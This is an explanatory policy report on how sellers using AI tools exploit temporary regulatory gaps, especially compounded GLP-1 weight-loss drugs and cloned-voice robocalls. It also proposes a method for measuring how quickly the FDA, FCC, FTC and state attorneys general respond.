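# How fast AI-enabled operators exploit temporary regulatory gaps, and how fast regulators respond

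## What a temporary regulatory gap is and which agencies can close it

Los Angeles entrepreneur Matthew Gallagher spent two months and about $20,000 building Medvi, a company that sells weight-loss drugs online, and opened it in September 2024 (The Star, *How AI helped 1 man (and his brother) build a US$1.8 billion*, 2026, a reprint of a New York Times profile). About 17 months later, on February 20, 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent Medvi a warning letter, a formal notice that its conduct appeared unlawful. The letter concerned misleading claims on a website (Buntz, *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi*, 2026). Gallagher says that the site belonged to an outside marketer and that his company never received a letter. However, the FDA addressed the letter to Medvi LLC. Harrison Dupré asked whether that was Gallagher's company but got no reply (*AI-Powered Drug Marketer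 Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients*).

A temporary regulatory gap is a period in which people can do something that regulators would normally stop, because the law allows it for the moment, it is unclear whether the law covers it, or the responsible agencies have not acted. An AI-enabled operator is a person or firm that uses AI to write software, make advertisements, clone voices or handle customers, whether or not the product is AI. Gallagher, for example, sells drugs and relied on two outside platforms for doctors, pharmacies and shipping. "It's not an AI company, but I did it with AI," he told the Times. A swindler who clones a politician's voice for phone calls is also an AI-enabled operator. The term applies regardless of how much of an operator's speed comes from AI.

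### Three kinds of gap

Some gaps begin with an exemption that lawmakers meant to be temporary. US law generally bars pharmacies from copying FDA-approved drugs, but it lets them compound those drugs (prepare them without the approval that a manufactured drug needs) while the approved product is in shortage. The two ingredients at issue in the weight-loss trade are semaglutide, sold as Wegovy and Ozempic, and tirzepatide, sold as Zepbound and Mounjaro. The FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over on December 19, 2024 and the semaglutide shortage over on February 21, 2025. Sellers who rely on such an exemption know that it will end, even if they don't know when.

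Other gaps exist because it is unclear whether an old law covers a new technique. In 1991 Congress restricted phone calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". A caller could argue that a cloned voice responding live was neither prerecorded nor artificial in the sense Congress meant. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the phone network, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial.

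A gap can also exist when a law is clear but nobody enforces it. An advertisement in which an invented doctor recommends a drug, with no sign that he is invented, is deceptive under consumer law far older than generative AI, so regulators need no new legal theory to object to it. Yet when Buntz searched Meta's public ad library for "medvi" on April 3, 2026, more than 5,000 active ads appeared, many under the names of apparently fabricated physicians, including "Professor Albust Dongledore". Medvi has since stated that it prohibits such advertising.

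A single market can pass from one kind of gap to another. When the shortages ended, many sellers added an ingredient such as vitamin B12 to the weight-loss drugs and argued that the mixture was no longer "essentially a copy" of the approved product, so an exemption that had closed gave way to a dispute about what the rule covered. On April 1, 2026 the FDA replied that such a mixture may still be a copy unless the prescriber documents a significant difference for the particular patient. Plain copying went on as well: according to CBS News' *Will an FDA crackdown curb access to cheaper GLP-1 weight-loss drugs?*, the agency warned a major compounding pharmacy that it had broken federal law by making copies in "inordinate amounts". (GLP-1 drugs, the class to which these medicines belong, imitate a gut hormone that curbs appetite.)

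Agencies sometimes blur these categories through enforcement discretion, in which they announce that they will not act against certain violations for a time or under certain conditions. The FDA did this for two to three months after each shortage ended so that compounders could stop in an orderly way. Because the FDA published an end date, the policy worked much like an extension of the exemption.

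The remedy depends on the kind of gap. A fixed end date does not resolve doubt about whether conduct is legal, but a clarifying ruling can. If everybody already knows the conduct is illegal, a ruling does not help and somebody has to bring a case.

### Why the law runs late

Technology generally changes faster than the law that governs it, a mismatch scholars call the pacing problem. In the standard statement of the problem, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, the law professor Gary Marchant (2011) argued that emerging technologies are accelerating while legal institutions are, if anything, slowing down. Legislatures deadlock, agencies have to produce more and more analysis before they can issue a rule, and courts take years. As a result, some problems fall under obsolete rules and others under no meaningful oversight.

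One of Marchant's examples is the US antitrust case against Microsoft, in which an appeals court in 2001 had to judge conduct that was six years old and software that was already out of date. Another is the Delaney Clause of 1958, which banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Scientists soon learned that a great many substances do so at very high doses, but the courts refused to let agencies excuse trivial risks, and Congress did not change the law until 1996. A law that lags can therefore be too strict as well as too lax. Marchant chose these examples to illustrate a thesis, calls some of them anecdotal, and concedes that scholars dispute how much rule-making has slowed. These cases do not establish how long a typical gap lasts.

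Larry Downes, who writes about technology and business, put the same idea in a slogan: "Technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *Even Chinese Communists Understand the Fundamental Law of Disruption*, 2011). The slogan fits the drug sellers only loosely, because what moved fast at Medvi was a business, which its founder built from tools anyone could buy, in a market that larger telehealth companies had already opened.

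Some of the delay is also deliberate. Margan, in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, an article for the American Academy of Actuaries, gives two good reasons for waiting. Early rules may stifle something useful, and many inventions fail, which would waste the work of regulating them. Margan also describes "regulatory entrepreneurs", companies that deliberately enter a business where the law is unclear or hostile, grow quickly, and then use their customers as a lobby to get the law changed. The ride-hailing company Uber is the model. An operator in a temporary gap has an easier task because it doesn't need to change the law. It only needs to earn enough before the gap closes, and it can then move to another product if its website and advertising methods will work for that too.

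The British scholar David Collingridge described the risk of waiting to regulate a technology, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid the harm a technology may do, people must know about the harm and still be able to change the technology, but Collingridge argued that these two conditions seldom hold together. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes him as writing, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. He advised preferring decisions that people can correct later at low cost, which is the thinking behind many rules with expiry dates and built-in reviews.

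The dilemma fits some temporary gaps better than others. It fits voice cloning, because regulators could not know in advance which uses would do damage. It fits compounded drugs less well, because the risks of selling unapproved medicines were familiar long before 2024. But the second half of the dilemma, that change gets harder over time, does apply to them. Medvi alone reported 250,000 customers by the end of 2025. Some people who buy from such sellers cannot afford the branded drugs, and an agency that closes the gap late has to take away the cheaper versions they already use.

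### The objection that general law already applies

Critics of the pacing problem reply that law does not need to keep up with each technology, because the general rules on fraud and consumer protection already cover it. The classic version of this argument is a 1996 essay by Frank Easterbrook, a US federal appeals judge, who compared a special law of cyberspace to a "law of the horse". Many court cases involve horse sales or people kicked by horses, but he argued that a student who wants to understand them should study the general law of contracts and injuries. On this view, the existing rules against posing as a doctor also apply when software generates the fake doctor.

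Recent enforcement gives the critics considerable support. The FDA sent about 30 warning letters to telehealth companies in the batch that included Medvi's. According to Fierce Pharma's *FDA ramps up crackdown on GLP-1 drug compounding*, the agency accused sellers of implying that compounded drugs had FDA approval or had gone through clinical trials. It could have brought the same charges against a printed catalogue. Lawyers at Venable drew a similar lesson from a 2026 lawsuit against the telehealth company Hims & Hers over its handling of health data. In Law360's *Hims & Hers Suit Spotlights Health Data-Sharing Privacy Risks*, they pointed out that privacy principles developed under consumer protection law, before the newer comprehensive privacy statutes, remain in force.

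Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, reject Easterbrook's view for AI. They argue that AI systems are opaque, act with some autonomy and create risks that spread through whole institutions, so general principles no longer suffice. That may be right about a model that screens job applicants, but it has little bearing on an operator who uses an image generator to make an advertisement, because the advertisement can deceive viewers whether or not anyone knows how the generator works. One of their own examples also counts against their argument. They present ChatGPT as a technology that outran its regulators, but they also mention Italy's temporary ban, which the country's privacy authority imposed four months after the chatbot's release, using the European Union's existing data protection law.

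General law can work quickly against one famous company, but with thousands of small sellers an agency first has to notice the conduct. The FDA's letters cite reviews of the sellers' websites in December 2025, two to three months before the letters went out, so most of Medvi's 17 months had passed before the review that produced its letter. The delay was not due to a lack of legal authority. The objection is therefore strongest where a clear law goes unenforced. It is weaker for cloned voices, where someone had to decide whether the existing wording of the law applied, and it does not apply to an exemption that Congress wrote on purpose. Currie and colleagues also argue persuasively that the United States splits oversight among agencies such as the FDA and the Federal Trade Commission, and that some conduct falls between them.

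### Who can act

The FDA regulates the safety, approval and labeling of drugs, along with food, medical devices and other products. It has unusual control over the compounding exemption because it decides when a shortage begins and ends. It usually starts action against a seller with a warning letter. FDA's *Viv Health, Inc. dba VIV RX* (2026) is a typical one, and objects to false or misleading claims about compounded drugs on a telehealth company's website. Recipients of the February letters had 15 days to respond. A warning letter does not impose a fine or order the company to do anything. To compel a company, the FDA has to go to court through the Justice Department, where it can ask for an injunction or the seizure of goods. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges in serious cases. Letters take little enough effort to send in batches, but each applies only to the company it names.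 In June 2026 the FDA sent 25 more to telehealth companies, some of which had claimed that their drugs came from an "FDA-approved pharmacy", according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026).

The FCC regulates communication by phone, radio, television, satellite and cable. It acts against robocalls (automated calls that play a recorded or artificial voice) mainly under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The commission can propose a fine against a caller and then confirm it in an order, but the Justice Department has to sue if the caller does not pay. The FCC's authority over phone carriers is often more useful, because carriers can't hide the way callers can. It can demand that a carrier stop passing on suspicious traffic, and it can remove a carrier from a registry that other companies must check before accepting its calls,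 which in effect cuts it off from the network. The Act also lets people who receive illegal calls sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 for willful violations. The commission has no comparable authority over advertisements on social media sites.

Those fall mainly to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices "unfair or deceptive" business practices across most of the economy. These can include fabricated testimonials, hidden subscription charges and broken privacy promises. *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the FTC sued the company in July 2026, alleging that it illegally shared patients' health data with advertisers and misled its customers. The company called the allegations "baseless". The FTC can order a firm to stop a practice after an administrative hearing, or ask a federal court for an injunction.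 But in 2021 the Supreme Court removed the commission's preferred way of obtaining refunds, and it generally cannot fine a company for a first deception unless the conduct also breaks a specific rule or statute. By a long-standing agreement, the FTC leaves most prescription drug advertising to the FDA, so a fake doctor who promotes a prescription drug falls near the boundary between the two agencies' responsibilities.

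State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the 50 states, enforce consumer protection statutes that mostly resemble the FTC's. They can demand documents, sue for an injunction and refunds, and in many states collect a penalty for each violation, including the first. They need no federal agency's permission and can usually pursue companies based in other states. Law360's *Kentucky AG Sues NY Telehealth Co. Over Abortion Pill Ads* describes a suit against a New York company for advertising at Kentucky gas stations and over the state fair. States can also join a federal case, as regulators in California and Utah did against Hims & Hers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Hims & Hers Shares Health Data, Misleads Users*. They can also press the companies that operators depend on. In December 2025 a bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general complained to Meta in a letter about weight-loss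 advertisements with AI-generated before-and-after pictures. Such a letter has no legal force, and an order that one state wins in its own courts usually protects only that state's residents, so the operator can keep selling in other states.

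## How to measure the speed of exploitation and of response

Because so many agencies can act, a statement such as "regulators took six months" means little without the regulator, the action, and the starting date. A workable method is to fix six dates for each case and calculate the time between them. Choosing the dates is hard because a defensible choice at almost any step can change the result by months.

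### Six dates and four lags

In the order in which they usually fall, the dates are:

1. the day the gap opened
2. the day the operator entered, counted from its first sale, call or advertisement
3. the day of the first public report or complaint about the conduct
4. the day of the first official act aimed at the conduct
5. the day the conduct became officially unlawful
6. the day of the first formal action against an operator

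Four lags follow from them:

- Entry lag = date 2 − date 1
- Notice lag = date 3 − date 2
- Response lag = date 4 − date 3
- Enforcement lag = date 6 − date 5

Exposure is the total number of sales, customers, calls or views an operator accumulates during a lag. If its monthly sales are s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, its exposure over those n months is s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ. Exposures can be compared only if they use the same unit.

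### An invented example

Suppose an agency suspends a rule on January 1. A seller opens on March 1, makes $10,000 in sales in its first month, and doubles its sales every month after that. A newspaper describes the trade on July 1. On September 1 the agency publishes guidance that the suspension will end, and it ends on November 1. The seller keeps selling until a warning letter arrives on March 1 of the following year.

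| Period | From | To | Length | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry lag | Agency suspends the rule, January 1 | Seller opens, March 1 | 2 months | none |
| Notice lag | Seller opens, March 1 | Newspaper report, July 1 | 4 months | $150,000 |
| Response lag | Newspaper report, July 1 | Guidance, September 1 | 2 months | $480,000 |
| Between guidance and the rule's return | Guidance, September 1 | Suspension ends, November 1 | 2 months | $1.92 million |
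| Enforcement lag | Suspension ends, November 1 | Warning letter, March 1 | 4 months | $38.4 million |

The notice lag and the enforcement lag both last four months, but the exposure during the enforcement lag is 256 times larger. The seller takes $630,000 in its first six months and $40.95 million in its first twelve, so doubling the time multiplies the exposure by 65. Sales that double monthly add up to (2ⁿ − 1) times the first month's sales after n months, so doubling a lag that starts on opening day from n to 2n months multiplies the exposure by 2ⁿ + 1.

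Saving a month also has the same effect at any stage in the chain. If the newspaper had noticed in June and every later date had moved up with it, the seller's total would have been $20.47 million, half the actual amount, even though very little money changed hands during the notice lag.

No real seller doubles its sales every month for long; after two years the invented one would be taking $84 billion a month. Once sales level off, exposure rises only in proportion to time, so measurements of real cases should use actual monthly figures, or a range where those are missing. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases of people cheating the organizations they worked for. The median loss was $40,000 when the fraud came to light within six months, $100,000 at seven to twelve months, and $1.115 million after more than five years.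 Frauds in the last group lasted more than ten times as long as those in the first and cost about 28 times as much, so losses grew faster than in proportion to time but far more slowly than they would with monthly doubling. Part of the rise reflects who committed the fraud. Frauds by owners and executives ran for a median of 23 months and cost $20,700 a month, against 8 months and $6,300 for ordinary employees. A comparison of operators could mislead in the same way if the ones that regulators reach last are also the ones that grow fastest.

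Kim (2026), in *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, models exposure for generative AI as a whole. Kim draws S-shaped curves for the spread of the technology and the coverage of regulation, and treats the area between them as the burden on society. With dates from the European Union's AI Act, starting a year earlier cuts the area by 64.2%, while halving the two-year rollout cuts it by only 30.3%. Most of that result comes from the way Kim set up the curves. The area between them is roughly the distance between their midpoints, here 1.67 years, and an earlier start moves the regulatory midpoint by a full year, compared with six months for a faster rollout. Kim also uses the growth of computing power as a stand-in for the technology's spread, and describes the figures as illustrative. They are weak evidence about any actual agency, although the same formula would work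 with a real sales curve.

### How the choice of date changes the answer

When a gap begins with an exemption, an official notice usually gives the opening date. When the gap comes from doubt about an old law, the closest equivalent is the day an ordinary buyer could first get the tool that raised the doubt, though two careful people may choose dates a year apart. When a law is clear but nobody enforces it, often no event opens the gap, and it is better to leave the entry lag blank than to invent a start date.

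The measured speed of exploitation also depends on which operator is chosen. The first operator shows how quickly anyone spotted the opening. The largest accounts for most of the exposure but may enter later, once others have shown that the trade is profitable. Medvi entered late, so its launch date would overstate how long the trade took to start.

The first public report is usually taken to be either a press article or a complaint to an official body. Suppose that a customer in the example had complained to a state consumer office on May 1, two months before the newspaper report. Counting from the complaint shortens the notice lag from four months to two and lengthens the response lag from two months to four. The total is still six months, but more of the delay is attributed to government. Complaints often stay in agency files, so outsiders who have only press dates will tend to make agencies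 look faster than they were.

The first official act is even harder to identify. In the example, the response lag is two months if guidance counts, four if only the return of the binding rule counts, and eight if only action against the seller counts. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), an article about AI-driven robots, proposes counting a response only if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal review, or delivers funded support to the people affected. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. This test guards against agencies taking credit for a press release, but it may be too strict for trades in which a statement from the regulator is enough to make some sellers or their suppliers withdraw. The response lag defined above ends with the first official act of any kind, so the lag to the first act with legal force should be reported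 alongside it.

Agencies and their auditors also disagree about which end date to use. Insurance Journal's *Report Says NHTSA Fails to Meet Internal Timelines in Defect Probes* (2023) describes an audit of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which investigates car defects. In a sample of investigations from 2018 and 2019, preliminary evaluations stayed open for an average of 617 days, against a target of 120. The agency's deputy administrator replied that it does not wait for an investigation to close before it holds a manufacturer accountable. Both may be right, because the auditors measured the time until the file closed, while the official was referring to the first pressure on the carmaker.

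There can also be two unlawful dates if the agency allows a wind-down period, as the FDA did after each shortage. The agency's speed is fairly judged from the end of that period, but the time that sales continued without the exemption runs from the day the exemption ended.

Some conduct, such as advertising with fake doctors, was unlawful from the start, and counting from the statute would give an absurd enforcement lag of most of a century. The count should therefore begin at the operator's entry or the unlawful date, whichever is later:

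Enforcement lag = first action − the later of (unlawful date, entry date)

If the agency in the example had never suspended its rule, the seller would have been breaking it from March 1. The enforcement lag would be twelve months instead of four, and the exposure would be $40.95 million. When the first official act is also the first action against that seller, this lag equals the notice lag plus the response lag, so the sum can be used to check the dates.

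A declaratory ruling, in which an agency states how an existing law applies, is also hard to date because lawyers can say that the conduct was unlawful all along. The date of the ruling is still the better official starting point, since operators could dispute the matter until then. If an agency acts against an operator before issuing its ruling, the enforcement lag is negative. The negative value is worth keeping because it shows that the agency was willing to act without the ruling.

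### Errors in choosing and counting cases

Cases usually become well known because the response was slow or the harm was dramatic. A company that an agency stops in its second week rarely gets press coverage. An average of the lags in well-known cases will therefore overstate how long regulators take to respond, and it will leave out the gaps that somebody closed quietly with a phone call.

Public databases of AI incidents do not solve this problem. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) draws on 9,705 entries from three such databases, with one news article per entry, and covers only responses that became public. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), a study of what happens after AI systems cause harm, kept 480 of its initial 1,365 records. It removed scams and impersonation, which would include phone calls made with an AI-cloned voice. That suited the study's question,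 but the sample cannot be used to time responses to such conduct.

Sampling the sellers advertising today introduces another bias, because a seller that lasts two years is far more likely to be advertising on any given day than one that lasts two weeks. The remedy is to choose the cases before knowing how they ended, such as every drug shortage that began in a certain year or every seller that launched in a certain month, and follow them all. This still misses conduct that nobody detects. ACFE's *The Impact of Fraud at U.S. Public Companies Benchmarking Report* (2025) makes the same point about company fraud, and adds that about half of internal frauds last more than a year before anyone finds them, so totals for recent years are probably incomplete.

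Leaving out unfinished cases, which have no end date, makes an agency look quick. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces US campaign finance law, publishes its average time from receiving a matter to closing it. The average was 502 days in fiscal 2025, according to the commission's *Status of Enforcement* (2026). The entry for the first half of fiscal 2026 is "N/A" because the commission closed nothing, though 253 cases were open. The average can also make an agency look slower when it closes more cases. In fiscal 2020 the commission closed 37 matters in an average of 530 days. In 2022 it closed 245, and the average rose to 811 days, probably because it was clearing old files.

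A better practice is to record an unfinished lag as "at least" its current length. Suppose three of five sellers received a first formal action after 3, 5 and 8 months, and the other two have gone 14 and 20 months without one. The finished cases average 5.3 months, but the median of all five is 8 and will stay 8 however long the last two take. When more than half the cases are unfinished, or many are recent, statisticians use survival analysis, which estimates the share of cases still open at each age, using all the cases followed that long.

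The last error is to assume that the conduct ends when a regulator acts. *At the Half No Free Kicks in FDA's 2026 Enforcement* (Epstein Becker Green, 2026) reports that the FDA sent telehealth companies two batches of letters in 2026, after an earlier wave in September 2025, which suggests that the first wave did not end the problem. *Inside Warning Letters* (Li and Gibbs, 2025) examined 3,678 FDA warning letters issued since January 2020. Only 11.7% had a close-out letter, which confirms that the recipient fixed the problem, and it came after an average of 486 days. The paper attributes part of the low rate to the FDA's limited resources, so a missing close-out letter does not prove that the violation continued. But the public record seldom shows when the conduct ended, so someone has to check the seller's website and record the stopping date separately. If the invented seller had ignored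 its letter for one month, it would have taken in another $40.96 million, slightly more than in the whole year before.

### What agencies already measure

Several agencies time parts of their own work. Li and Gibbs found that the FDA took an average of 124 days from the end of an inspection to issue a warning letter, although its manual implies about 30 working days. Posting the letter online took another 19 days on average. One letter took 355 days to appear, so the posting date may matter more to the public than the date on the letter. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Failing in RIA Enforcement Duties* (2019) reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, averaged 25 months from opening a matter to its first enforcement action in fiscal 2018, against a target of 20. It filed 49% of first actions within two years, against a target of 65%.

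The Environmental Protection Agency wanted to shorten the time from identifying a violation to correcting it. EPA's *Data Quality Record for Long-Term Performance Goal* (2018) explains that the agency began with one part of that period it could already track, by counting the civil court cases more than two and a half years old in which nobody had yet filed a complaint. There were 129 at the start, about half of all cases awaiting a complaint. That number would also fall if the agency dropped old cases.

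These figures all start from something the agency did or received, such as an inspection or a new file. They exclude any earlier time, including the notice lag and, for Medvi, most of its 17 months.

In public health, the 7-1-7 target covers the whole chain from emergence to response. It asks health authorities to detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible body within one day, and complete the early response within seven more. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) applied the target to 1,435 events in Thailand. Officials met the detection target in 85% of events, the notification target in 73% and the response target in 83%, but they met all three in only half. An agency that reports good results for one stage can therefore still be slow overall. The scheme also has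 written rules for when an outbreak begins, and it records the start and completion of the response separately. These practices would settle many of the arguments described above.

Speed can be measured only if someone records the dates. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection* found complete dates for two of the 25 outbreaks recorded in South Sudan between 2013 and July 2023. After the country adopted the 7-1-7 target, seven of nine outbreaks had complete dates.

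For regulators of businesses, none of the datasets above links an operator's launch date to the first complaint and the first official act, and none measures the delay of guidance, the time between the first request for an answer and the answer. Enforcement rates, the share of operators that an agency acts against, are also missing, because nobody has a count of the operators. Liu recommends reporting coverage alongside speed, because an agency can respond promptly to the few cases it sees while missing most cases. By Li and Gibbs's count, the FDA issued a one-day record of 68 warning letters on September 9, 2025, most of them to online pharmacies and sellers of compounded drugs. Without a count of these businesses, nobody can tell what share of them received letters.

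## The shortage exemption for compounded weight-loss drugs and how it was closed

The closing of the exemption for compounded weight-loss drugs is unusually easy to time because the FDA published a date for each step. The agency stayed within about two weeks of its announced deadlines. But sellers kept selling under a different justification, and the FDA took much longer to deal with that.

The trade depended on two drugs, semaglutide and tirzepatide. The Danish company Novo Nordisk sells semaglutide as Ozempic for type 2 diabetes and as Wegovy for weight loss. The American company Eli Lilly sells tirzepatide as Mounjaro and Zepbound for the same two purposes. Patients usually inject the drugs once a week, though Novo also makes semaglutide tablets. According to Bloomberg Government, each company holds the only FDA approval for its drug. When demand exceeded supply in 2022, compounders made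 up the difference because no generic manufacturer could.

### Who may copy a drug, and when

A company normally needs FDA approval before it sells a new drug. It must also label the drug with adequate directions and follow federal manufacturing standards. Two sections of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act relax these requirements for compounders.

Section 503A lets state-licensed pharmacies and physicians skip all three requirements, but only for a drug they prepare for an individual patient with a prescription. Section 503B applies to outsourcing facilities, which can make drugs without prescriptions and ship them to clinics to keep in stock. These facilities don't need approval either, but they must follow the manufacturing standards, submit to FDA inspections and report adverse events (injuries and side effects).

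Under section 503A, a pharmacy may not make what is "essentially a copy" of a commercially available drug "regularly or in inordinate amounts". In a running notice to compounders, the FDA (2026) sets out how it decides whether something is a copy. The test comes down to three questions:

1. Does the compounded drug have the same active ingredient, in the same, a similar or an easily substitutable strength?
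2. Can patients take the commercial drug by the same route, such as an injection?
3. Has the prescriber documented a change that makes a significant difference for this particular patient?

If the answers are yes, yes and no, the FDA treats the drug as a copy, but it does not currently act against a pharmacy that fills four or fewer prescriptions for that copy in a calendar month. Outsourcing facilities may not make copies at all, and they may not use a bulk active ingredient unless it is on the "503B bulks list", the FDA's list of substances for which there is a clinical need.

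A listed shortage lifts these limits. The FDA generally doesn't consider a drug commercially available while it is in shortage, so a pharmacy can copy it in any quantity as long as it has the prescriptions. An outsourcing facility can also make copies, including from bulk ingredients. But the drug has to be on the shortage list when the facility makes the copy, when it ships it and when the patient receives it, so stock made lawfully during a shortage would become unlawful to sell once the shortage ended.

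A telehealth company usually fits neither section because it doesn't make the drug. It advertises the drug and connects customers with a prescriber and a pharmacy. The FDA can object to the company's claims about the drug, but whether the drug is an unlawful copy depends mainly on what the pharmacy does.

### How the FDA ended the exemption

On October 2, 2024, the FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over. It reminded compounders of the limits on copying but announced no wind-down period. Medvi had opened the month before. The Outsourcing Facilities Association, a trade group, challenged the decision in a federal court in Texas, and by October 22 the agency was reconsidering it. On December 19, 78 days after the first announcement, the FDA reached the same conclusion. This time it gave pharmacies 60 days to stop, until February 18, 2025, and outsourcing facilities 90 days, until March 19,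 saying it wanted to avoid disrupting patients' treatment.

The association then asked the court for a preliminary injunction to block the decision while the case went on. The FDA said it would hold off on enforcement until its deadline or the court's ruling on that request, whichever came later. The judge denied the injunction on March 5, so the pharmacies' wind-down period ended 15 days after the original deadline.

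The semaglutide shortage ended in a similar way. The FDA declared it over on February 21, 2025, and set deadlines to stop compounding of April 22 for pharmacies and May 22 for outsourcing facilities. The association sued again, and the judge denied its second request for an injunction on April 24. Although both requests failed, the litigation still helped the association's side. The FDA stopped tolerating tirzepatide compounding by pharmacies 154 days after it first declared that shortage over.

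Most of the letters in the FDA's first wave of warnings carried the date September 9, 2025. Counting to that date gives a different enforcement lag for each drug and each kind of compounder:

| Drug and compounder | Shortage declared over | FDA's tolerance ended | Days from then to September 9, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tirzepatide, pharmacies | December 19, 2024 | March 5, 2025 | 188 |
| Tirzepatide, outsourcing facilities | December 19, 2024 | March 19, 2025 | 174 |
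| Semaglutide, pharmacies | February 21, 2025 | April 24, 2025 | 138 |
| Semaglutide, outsourcing facilities | February 21, 2025 | May 22, 2025 | 110 |

The interval is 140 days if counted from the original April 22 deadline for pharmacies compounding semaglutide. The entry lag is harder to calculate because the FDA's notice gives only the year, 2022, for the start of both shortages.

### Three waves of letters about advertising

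The September letters were about advertising, so the table does not show how long the FDA took to act against copying. According to Wilson Sonsini's *FDA Sends Warning Letters to More Than 50 GLP-1 Compounders and Manufacturers* (2025), the agency objected to claims that compounded products were "generic" versions of approved drugs or had the "same active ingredient". Novo Nordisk and Eli Lilly also received letters, over a television special that the FDA said was misleading about their drugs' safety. The agency had just begun a general crackdown on drug advertising, which probably explains the timing of the letters better than the end of the wind-down does.

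PBS News' *FDA takes aim at telehealth companies* (2025) reported that the letters marked the first time federal health officials had gone after telehealth companies for promoting unofficial versions of prescription drugs. One recipient was Hims & Hers, which had built a multibillion-dollar business around cheaper versions of the obesity injections.

The second wave, 30 letters dated February 20, 2026, included one to Medvi and became public on March 3. The FDA again objected to claims that compounded drugs were the same as approved ones, and also to companies putting their own name on a drug in a way that implied they had made it. The agency said it had sent thousands of letters about misleading drug advertisements in six months, more than in the previous decade. On June 16, it posted another 25 letters from that month, to companies such as Ready Med and Maximus Health. Some of the companies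 were calling their compounded drugs clinically studied.

So nine months after the first wave, the FDA was still objecting to claims of much the same kind, though perhaps from different sellers.

The FDA had good practical reasons to start with advertising. Its staff can read a website from their desks, but they have to examine prescriptions to show that a pharmacy is making unlawful copies.

### The one-day response to the Hims & Hers pill

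The FDA's fastest response in the episode took one day. On Thursday, February 5, 2026, Hims & Hers said that it would sell a deeply discounted version of Novo's new Wegovy pill. Novo quickly called this illegal and promised legal action. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Targets Copycat Weight Loss Drugs in Blow to Hims & Hers* (2026) reported that by Friday the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, had promised to move against companies selling copycat weight-loss drugs. In *FDA Intends to Take Action Against Non-FDA-Approved GLP-1 Drugs*, Makary named Hims & Hers and said that the agency would restrict the active ingredients that such companies rely on. In March, Fierce Healthcare's *FDA ramps up crackdown on GLP-1 drug compounding* reported that the company had backed down in response to legal threats.

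The Hims & Hers case shows how fast a regulator can respond when it doesn't have to look for the conduct. Hims & Hers, a large company, announced its plan publicly, and a rival with a patent and a strong financial motive complained almost immediately. The commissioner only had to issue a statement. The response lag was one day by the definitions used here, but the statement was not a formal action and imposed nothing on the company. Restricting ingredients, as promised, takes much longer.

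Novo's own patent infringement lawsuit against Hims & Hers probably did more. The companies settled in March. Hims & Hers agreed to sell Wegovy and Ozempic and stop advertising compounded versions, while Novo dropped the suit but kept the right to revive it, according to PharmaVoice. Unlike the FDA, Novo could offer Hims & Hers a supply of the branded drugs to sell instead.

The FDA had already sent Hims & Hers a warning letter telling it to remove "false and misleading" statements from its website, but that did not prevent the company from announcing its pill about five months later.

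### "Personalized" mixtures and the Empower letter

After the shortages ended, the compounders' best remaining argument was the third question in the copy test. A pharmacy may still make a version of a commercial drug if a particular patient needs something different, such as a lower dose or a formula without an ingredient they are allergic to. Sellers started to describe their products as "personalized", often citing added vitamin B12 as the difference. National Law Review's *Not Joking Around* (2026) calls this the "post-shortage playbook".

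The FDA answered the B12 argument on April 1, 2026, 342 days after the wind-down period for semaglutide pharmacies ended. It said it may treat a mixture of semaglutide and B12 as a copy if patients take it by the same route as the commercial products and the amount of each ingredient is within 10% of the commercial strength. The agency did not need a new rule to apply this test to a product that many companies were already selling. FDA's *Regulatory Policy Information*, a dated list of its compounding policies, shows that it finalized the test, in its guidance on "essentially copies," in January 2018.

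The example was also narrow, so a seller could use a different additive, or a strength more than 10% away from the commercial one, and say that the FDA had not described its product. And guidance does not bind the courts. The Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* (2024) that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so a compounder could ask a court to decide what "essentially a copy" means. National Law Review predicts such challenges.

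The FDA acted most directly against the mixtures on September 18, 2026, with a warning letter to Empower Pharmacy, a large compounder in Houston. FDA investigators had inspected the pharmacy from November 3 to 14, 2025, according to the agency's *Inspectional Observations* (2025). The letter came 308 days after the inspection ended, about two and a half times the average delay that Li and Gibbs found. Empower sent the FDA several replies during that time, which may explain part of the delay.

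*美FDA警示Empower Pharmacy複方用藥 503A藥局合規性受嚴格檢視* (康, 2026), a Chinese-language article, summarizes the FDA's letter to Empower Pharmacy, drawing on an analysis by the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney. The FDA examined mixtures of tirzepatide with niacinamide (a form of vitamin B3) and of semaglutide with B12. Some prescriptions did not include a judgment that the individual patient needed the change, and others repeated the same wording for large numbers of patients. The agency said that adding niacinamide or B12 was not enough to show a significant difference, and it cited Empower's production volume as a sign that the claimed differences were a pretext.

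The FDA also objected that telehealth platforms offered prescribers preset menus of products. Empower replied that its contracts required doctors to use independent judgment. In the FDA's view, such a contract does not help if the software steers the doctor to a preselected answer. This part of the letter could affect many other telehealth companies, because preset menus are how they handle large numbers of patients quickly.

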